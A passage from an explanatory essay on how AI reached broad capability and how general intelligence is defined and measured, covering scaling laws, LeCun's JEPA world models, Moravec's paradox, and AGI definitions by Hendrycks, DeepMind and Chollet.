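Here x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. If a block isn't useful, F(x) can stay near zero and x passes through almost unchanged. Training also becomes easier. The program adjusts early layers based on how a small change in x affects the final loss, and the rate of change of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x). The 1 keeps the signal from vanishing over many layers even where F′(x) is small. The 2015 winner had 152 layers. A transformer has residual connections around both main parts of every layer, and GPT-3 stacked 96 such layers. Ideas were also borrowed in the other direction, since the LSTM, a 1997 network for sequences, already carried information forward by addition.

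Pretraining followed by fine-tuning took longer to spread from vision to language. By 2018 vision researchers usually started with a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it, while most language researchers still trained a new network for each task. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder adapted the vision procedure to language in a method called ULMFiT. They trained a network to predict the next word in 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued training it on the kind of text it would classify, such as film reviews, and then fine-tuned it to classify that text. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. OpenAI's first GPT, released later in 2018, was a transformer that was also pretrained and then fine-tuned. In 2020, GPT-3 could do many tasks without fine-tuning.

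In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer to images. They cut each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which their Vision Transformer processed much as a language model processes words. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images, it reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, a point better than the best convolutional network with the same pretraining. Convolution, one of the few things Sutton had listed as still built in, was therefore helpful only when data were scarce. This is good evidence that one design suits both words and pictures. Some versions of CLIP, an image network that learned from captions, used the same design, as did many later models trained on text and images together.

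DeepMind soon tried the same design on far more than words and pictures. *A Generalist Agent* (Scott Reed and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a transformer with 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted text, image squares, button presses and robot arm movements into a single kind of token sequence and trained the network to predict what came next. With one set of weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm, whereas DQN had needed a separate network for every game. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

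Gato could do many tasks mainly because its makers had collected data from many tasks. Much of that data was recorded play by programs that had each mastered one task. When the researchers tested Gato on four tasks they had left out of training, it needed further examples of each, and on one of them, an Atari boxing game, the earlier training gave no advantage. Gato showed that one network can learn many skills, but it provided much weaker evidence that those skills help one another.

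Reed and colleagues expected a generally capable agent to come from more data, computing power and weights, and an ever wider range of tasks. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote that expectation and reject it. They argue that a single network has to minimise a weighted average of its losses on all tasks, so if the best weights differ between tasks, any compromise must do worse than a set of specialists. They therefore recommend a system that passes each task to a suitable agent. The mathematics shows that the penalty for using a single network is greater than zero, but it could still be very small, because a large network given a description of the task can use different parts for different tasks and the same parts for overlapping skills.

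### The scaling laws

Branwen was confident in larger models partly because of the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had measured a few months earlier. These laws describe pretraining loss, which is a pretrained model's average loss per token on text it has not seen, so lower is better. They use natural logarithms instead of base 2.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained transformers of many sizes, up to about 1.5 billion weights. When data and training time were ample, the loss L depended on the number of weights N in a simple way:

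L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Multiplying the number of weights by 10 lowers the loss by about 16%, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. A loss of 3 would fall to about 2.5, and another tenfold increase would take it to about 2.1. Halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found laws of the same form for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and computing power (exponent 0.050).

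Taken literally, the formula implies that a large enough model would predict text perfectly, which can't be right, because writers are partly unpredictable. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more realistic law to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of tokens in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two are the loss added by having too few weights and too little data. The constants are uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they estimated the first term at about 1.82.

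This law implied that DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, was too big for its training data. The formula attributes 0.05 of Gopher's loss to its limited number of weights and 0.25 to its limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60.0%. So a difference of about 0.05 in loss went with a sizeable difference in what the models could do.

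Scaling laws have been highly predictive over limited ranges, but simple ones sometimes break down, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Laboratories also improve their methods as they go. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

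Even with a perfectly reliable law, nobody could predict which abilities appear at which loss, because the loss is an average. If an ability affects one token in 10,000 and saves 3 bits on it, acquiring it lowers the average by only 0.0003 bits, too little to notice on a graph. In 2020, GPT-3's scaling formula implied that a thousandfold increase in computing power would reduce the loss from about 1.73 to about 1.24. Branwen asked what abilities that would bring, answered "I don't know", and knew of nobody who did. When OpenAI published its loss figures six years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The laws gave laboratories good reason to expect better prediction, but the laboratories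 were guessing, correctly as it turned out, that better prediction would bring skill at programming or mathematics.

### Whether lower loss means greater generality

Critics object that a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more general. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a forum post from the GPT-3 period, rejected the enthusiasts' argument that falling loss leads to general intelligence. It predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, which refutes the forecast but not the objection, because those models had a great deal of training besides text prediction.

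Comparisons with people also support this. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the next token of ordinary internet text, and found that they did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was much less capable than a person in most other ways. The model was presumably better at predicting names, stock phrases and formatting, which make up much of any text. Branwen had claimed that a model that predicted every string of text as well as a person would have to understand everything. The small model was better on average, which is a much weaker condition because it could still fail on nearly every story like Ruth's.

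Developers' own figures now show a gap between pretraining loss and general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 149 on an index of general capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, 2026, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*). Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same difficulty in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan writes that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that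 follows.

A high loss can also be misleading. Vladimir Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, no matter how capable it is otherwise.

Defenders can reply that loss matters a great deal even if it isn't everything. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. He predicted each model's capability score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base, corrected for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. These two numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a given loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as for the best public models overall. That fraction is uncertain because there were only 19 models and the release date stood in for every other improvement. The analysis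 fits both Pachocki's view that later training builds on what the compressor has learned and Kaplan's warning that later training adds a lot.

Reinforcement learning is a learning method that can use large amounts of computing power, so its success fits Sutton's lesson well. It fits the strict scaling hypothesis less well, because developers changed what they trained networks to do as well as making them larger. Since 2012 they have kept layered networks and the gradual adjustment of weights, but the training goal has changed from predicting labels to predicting the next token and then to earning rewards. Sutton wanted AI agents that could "discover like we can". A network that learns only to predict human writing starts from what people have already discovered, but rewarding a model for correct proofs can lead it to one that nobody has written down.

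## The view that generality has to be learned from the physical world

Sutskever argued that a network can learn about the world by predicting text. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks text leaves out most of the world. He considers perception the hard part of intelligence and believes nobody has solved it yet.

Labelling photographs is only a small part of perception. Someone carrying hot tea through a crowded kitchen has to judge how far away the table is, where a running child will be in a second, and how hard to grip the cup. ImageNet tested none of these abilities, and language models learned to produce essays, programs and proofs without them. In LeCun's view, machines acquired a kind of reasoning first and still lack most of perception, whereas the usual account is that they mastered perception around 2015 and then moved on to reasoning.

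### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. As a result, we are so good at seeing that we don't notice the effort, but bad enough at algebra to find it hard.

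Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age can't alone explain why computers find it hard, since basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Doing the task better must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Such skills look easy because nearly everyone has them to a similar degree, whereas mathematical ability varies widely. Erdil also compares the human genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes at most, with the connections in a brain, which hold roughly 100 terabytes. The genome therefore can't contain the knowledge itself, only a good design for acquiring it. Erdil expected AI to take over programming and the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing or surgery, and events have so far followed that order.

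The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers ignore these because they find them boring or hopeless, so the tasks left over are bound to fit the paradox. Object recognition was itself a standard example until deep learning solved it. That is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law, but it doesn't show that the rest of perception will be as easy.

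### Why LeCun does not want to predict pixels

LeCun developed the convolutional network in the late 1980s. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years before text prediction took off. He hoped that a network trained this way would discover that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, and video turned out to be much harder.

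His explanation starts from the difference between words and sensor data. Sensor data are continuous, noisy and made up of very many numbers. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary has perhaps 100,000 entries. The number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each. A network could make a single best guess instead, but that guess would be an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a pixel in the next frame will be black (0) or white (255) with equal probability, depending on how a leaf flutters. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is 127.5, a grey that is certain to be wrong. Over a whole frame, such guesses produce a blur.

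Language models handle text by predicting one token at a time, even though there are far too many possible pages to list, so the number of possible images doesn't by itself show that predicting video can't work. Others have tried the same approach with video, cutting frames into small squares and predicting those. LeCun says "it doesn't work that well", because so much of the detail in the next frame is absent from the earlier ones. His argument is therefore strongest as the claim that a network trained to predict every pixel wastes much of its computation on details nobody could predict.

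LeCun proposes instead that a network learn an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details, and make its predictions in that representation. He takes the idea from science, where the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule.

LeCun wants such predictions for planning. A world model, in his sense, takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A system with one can compare many possible sequences of actions and pick the one that ends closest to its goal, even in a new situation. He thinks that a pure language model can't do this, and that developers have to train it for each of endlessly many kinds of question.

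According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and adds that nobody knows whether an internal representation of physical reality would bring general intelligence. The same article gives an example that supports LeCun's view. In 2024 researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, as one would expect if it had learned to continue directions without learning a usable map. The example is limited, though, because the model had learned from a single kind of text.

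### Joint-embedding prediction step by step

LeCun calls his design the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. "Embedding" is another word for a representation. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built the best-documented video version, V-JEPA 2, at Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

1. The training program cuts a short clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
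2. A first encoder turns the visible blocks into a representation.
3. A second encoder receives the whole clip and computes a representation of every block, including the hidden ones.
4. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the second encoder's representation of those blocks.
5. The program measures the error and adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

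In symbols, the loss is

loss = | P(E(x), m) − E′(y) |

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m marks the hidden positions, E and E′ are the two encoders, and P is the predictor. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

A JEPA's loss does not measure errors in predicted pixels. Assran and colleagues give the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels must predict the position of every blade of grass. A JEPA's encoders can leave out the blades and keep the path of a ball rolling across them.

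The design has an obvious loophole. If both encoders gave the same output for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the representation would be worthless. Researchers call this collapse. In V-JEPA 2, training never adjusts the second encoder directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, which prevents collapse in practice, although the theory behind the trick is thin. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, found a simpler method with one encoder. They add a penalty to the prediction error:

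loss = prediction error + 0.1 × penalty

The penalty grows as the representations depart from a distribution that is bell-shaped in every direction, which discourages the model from representing every input identically. The model has only 15 million weights and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained vision network, though the tests were small simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place.

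JEPA also lacks a training loss that tracks progress as well as the pretraining loss of language models does. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, explains that JEPA's target is a representation that changes during training, so the loss can fall without the features improving. Researchers therefore have to check progress on separate tasks.

### What the video models can do

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, plus a million ImageNet photographs without their labels. They then froze the encoder and trained a small classifier on its features to test them. The largest version scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a benchmark of hand movements that a system can identify only by following motion. Three leading image networks scored between 50% and 55%, although they beat V-JEPA 2's 85.1% on ImageNet by one to three points. These results fit the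 view that naming objects is only a small part of seeing, but the comparison was not controlled because the networks had different training data.

The researchers also had V-JEPA 2 predict what a cook in a video would do one second later, with five guesses from a list of 3,568 actions. It scored 39.7%, against 27.6% for the previous best system. It did worse when predicting further ahead.

For robot control, they kept the encoder frozen and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including the arm's movements. The robot received a picture of the goal. At each step, the program tried hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, refined the best ones, and carried out the movement whose predicted result looked most like the goal. The team compared this method with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted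 to the same arm. The success rates below come from ten trials per task in a laboratory that did not appear in the training data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose a movement, while Cosmos took four minutes. This supports LeCun's point about waste, although the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and other engineers might have got better results from it. V-JEPA 2 also had a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three goal pictures in the right order, and the researchers tried several camera positions until they found one that worked.

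V-JEPA 2 was poor at physical reasoning by human standards. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) describes a test with pairs of videos that are identical until something physically impossible happens in one of them. People almost always picked out the impossible one, while the video models of the time did little or no better than guessing.

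LeCun has since left Meta and founded a Paris company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), whose name reflects his dislike of the term "general" intelligence. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That month the company said in *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) that it was developing world models that ignore unpredictable details. Six months later its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, described a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The results above came from Meta and university groups, so AMI has so far produced little public evidence of its own.

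### How much data a child takes in

LeCun often defends his position with a calculation. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of roughly two bytes each has been trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data, and that text is too scarce to teach a system how the world works.

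The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that by July 2026 LeCun was putting both totals at about 10¹⁴ bytes. This removes the child's fiftyfold lead, though the comparison is still striking because a person would need some 400,000 years to read that much text. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) gives a lower estimate still, 474 kilobits per second for all the senses together, which is less than 1/300 of LeCun's early figure for the eyes alone. Erdil even holds that current AI systems use much more data than the brain does.

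Redundancy is a more serious weakness. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute takes in about 120 million bytes at LeCun's newer rate and learns almost nothing new. LeCun replies that this kind of learning needs redundancy, and he is right that a network can't predict a hidden block unless the visible ones contain clues to it. But redundancy can make video possible to learn from without making every byte informative, so we can't tell from the totals which source teaches more. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* points out that text is repetitive too. People blind from birth also develop general intelligence without any visual data, though they do learn from touch, sound and movement.

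### Replies from the other side

General-purpose models now solve open problems in mathematics and write large programs without anything like a child's experience of the world. This is partly consistent with LeCun's view, since he accepts that a language model can be trained to give better answers where a computer can check them, as it can with programs and proofs. It is harder to reconcile with Moravec's view that reasoning works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. Perhaps, as Sutskever's argument implies, language models learn enough of that knowledge from text. If so, a system can become good at reasoning before it masters perception, and LeCun's case is much stronger for folding laundry than for proving theorems.

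Video generators are a more direct challenge. Many of them use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to leave a clear picture. They avoid the blur by producing one plausible future instead of an average of all the plausible ones. Google's Veo 3 can also do some visual tasks that nobody trained it for. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) cites five recent projects that adapted pretrained video generators or image editors to control robots, which is the approach LeCun doubts.

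His side has evidence too. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which learning to predict, rather than learning to reconstruct images, made a network's features useful for choosing actions. More data, a larger network, longer training and sharper video also raised V-JEPA 2's average score on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. Both sides expect to gain from larger networks and more data, so their dispute is mainly about what a network should predict. Some robot researchers already combine the two approaches. *V-JEPA Policy* describes one system that adds JEPA-style prediction to a pretrained vision-language model, and another whose predictor starts from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

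## What would count as general intelligence

A language model that proves theorems but can't carry a cup of tea across a kitchen is close to general intelligence by some definitions and far from it by others. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 published definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this combines skill at tasks with the ability to adapt to new ones, and that definitions often stress only one of the two. A machine with enough training can be very skilled but have very little ability to adapt, so it could count as intelligent by a definition that stresses skill but not by one that stresses adaptation.

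### Breadth across many abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, they left out six physical or sensory domains of the human model, including touch, smell and bodily movement. A system could therefore score 100% without any of these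 abilities.

The 10 points for vision consist of 4 for perception, 3 for generating pictures and video, 2 for visual reasoning, such as mentally rotating a shape, and 1 for scanning a complicated scene, such as a maze. Perception covers five tasks, one of which is recognising objects. A system earns 2 points for proficiency at any one task and the other 2 only for proficiency at all five, including spotting physically impossible events in a video. A system that only labels photographs can therefore earn at most 2 points out of 100. To earn them, it must correctly label more than 85% of ImageNet images and 90% of a companion set of paintings, toys and other renditions. The 2012 ImageNet winner would miss the 85% mark even with five guesses per image, which gave it an accuracy of 84.7%.

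A system with perfect vision and no other ability would get 10 points, or 14 if it could also remember and manipulate what it had seen, which Hendrycks and colleagues count under working memory. The version of GPT-4 they assessed had no vision and got 27. GPT-5 got 57, including 4 for vision. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. In a typical memory test, the system is introduced to some fictional people and must recall their hobbies after two days' worth of other experiences, in a new session and without outside tools.

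Adding up the points lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while retaining nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total. A stricter rule would multiply the ten domain scores and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 a zero because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages the results of rules ranging from lenient to strict and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. The choice of rule alone can change the result by more than 30 points.

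Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving no total score. It lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic faculties at once. Perception covers sight, hearing and the direct reading of text, and object recognition is one of the 13 abilities listed under sight.

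For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system that falls behind people in any one faculty does not match human generality. A system with only perfect vision would cover just part of the perception faculty, since it could not hear, and would score near the bottom on most of the others. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they consider existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition inadequate.

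The two schemes also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off internet search in their memory tests because they think it can hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a system with its built-in tools, as long as the people it is compared with have the same tools. An assistant that looks up its own notes might pass a memory test under the second scheme but fail it under the first.

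Neither scheme centres on learning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth in the psychometric definition means covering many domains, which differs from generalising to conditions unlike anything in training. Hendrycks and colleagues do include unfamiliar problems, but mainly within the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning.

### Chollet's case for learning efficiency

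Chollet explains why skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a good player must have had a general ability to learn. A machine needs no such ability, because its makers can give it skill at chess and nothing else.

Developers can improve a program's skill at a task by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet imagines a program that is a large table of situations and correct responses. In a new situation, it copies the response from the most similar entry. Given unlimited examples, the table could master any video game, but it would be no better prepared for the next one, because the extra data would have improved its skill without improving its ability to generalise.

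Chollet thought the deep networks of 2019 were much like this table. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. He concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks.

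He distinguished four levels of generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A network that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across many related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
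| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in many domains | People |

Chollet used an image classifier as his standard example of local generalisation. In 2019 he judged that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. He added that test situations should be new to a system's developers as well as to the system. Otherwise a good score may reflect the engineers' foresight rather than the system's own ability to generalise.

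Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified notation:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Value is the importance that the person doing the measuring attaches to a task, and Chollet accepts that this is subjective. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training a system might go through. The other quantities rely on the lengths of computer programs. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task well enough, H(S) the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S | X) the length of the description that is still necessary if one already has X. Then:

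priors = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S)

difficulty = H(S | starting system, T) / H(S)

experience = sum over training steps of [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S)

T is the shortest program that scores perfectly on the training examples. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor T supplies, so it measures how far the real test differs from the training. Experience counts the useful new information in each training step. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb is counted again the next time it appears, so experience can exceed 1.

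Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game, and both eventually win 80% of their games. For both, skill is 0.8, value is 1, priors are 0.1 and difficulty is 0.5. The first program learns from a few dozen games, and its experience is 0.4. The second needs the same lessons many times, and its experience is 3.9.

First program: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8

Second program: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1

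The two programs would score the same on a card-playing benchmark, but on Chollet's measure the first is eight times as intelligent at this task. If an engineer writes a complete winning strategy into a third program, the starting system already contains the solution, so the difficulty is zero and the program scores zero, however well it plays. The same happens if the training games cover everything that can come up in the test, because T is then already a solution.

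Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, since no procedure can find the shortest program for every task. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as Chollet's ARC tests of unfamiliar puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. These systems are only a rough counterpart to the card players, because the survey compared the cost of running them, whereas Chollet's formula measures information.

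A critic might object that Chollet's definition leaves out much of what we value in intelligent people, since it can rank a quick beginner above a surgeon who took 20 years to become excellent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a largely sympathetic commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want a machine to do a particular task. His argument is strongest against inferring other abilities from high skill, as people did from ImageNet scores.

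When a user gives a pretrained model a new task, what it learned in pretraining is already part of its priors. The formula counts only the part of that knowledge that helps with the task, so training on large amounts of unrelated text lowers the model's score very little. A large language model could therefore score well on a truly new task, despite having trained on far more text than anyone could read.

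### The objection that people are specialists too

LeCun, who dislikes the word "general", is a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people are not general either. They argue that evolution fitted us for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we fail to notice the others because we can't do them. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but plays far worse than a program that an ordinary computer can run. Bats find their way by echoes, which people do badly.

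Chollet had already inferred from two route-finding tasks that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Given a map with a few points, people can quickly draw a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The tasks are mathematically similar, but only the first resembles finding one's way around. Chollet still used human intelligence as the standard because human tasks are the ones we know how to assess.

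Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. They require a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and reject most of the well-known ones for failing at least one of these requirements. They find the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because it presents human ability as general, and Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They propose instead "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

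Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that they had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In Hassabis's view, a brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without those limits.

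Like Liao and colleagues, Goldfeder and colleagues expect a set of specialists to outperform a single system, and this claim has more practical importance. Because resources are finite, they want one AI for predicting protein shapes and another for folding laundry. They appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But that average includes a vast number of problems with no pattern. Chollet notes that the tasks that arise in our universe are nothing like that mixture, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single system that does well at all the tasks people care about.

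Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal is closest to Chollet's, but the two differ in an important way if speed means elapsed time. A program that plays millions of practice games against itself in an afternoon learns quickly but needs an enormous amount of experience. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of such methods, which would score poorly under Chollet's formula. The proposal also leaves open which tasks count as useful. Many people already use "general intelligence" to mean a single system that could quickly become any specialist, so part of the disagreement is about the name.

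### Has it already arrived?

Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in the journal Nature that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply there and a longer version online, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they say the argument relies on benchmark scores and on success in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. That standard defines general intelligence by breadth and concerns only what a system does.

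Quattrociocchi and colleagues use a more demanding definition. Citing Legg and Hutter, they take AGI to mean competence that stays reliable in new situations and includes pursuing goals without constant human direction. Such competence would produce good benchmark scores, but so could other things, such as training on similar questions. In one of their examples, which is close to ImageNet, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons in 1964 to tell photographs with people from photographs without them. The pigeons went on to sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

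Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident. They take this to show that the same answer can come from a different and worse process. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore the process and consider only what a system can accomplish. The two views are closer than they look, because a bad process eventually produces bad answers on some test, as it did here when the evidence was uncertain.

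Other parts of the reply are weaker. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But productivity also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI, and the definition that Marcus signed with Hendrycks is explicitly not meant to predict automation. The reply also plays down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had attracted little attention. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, a famous subject.

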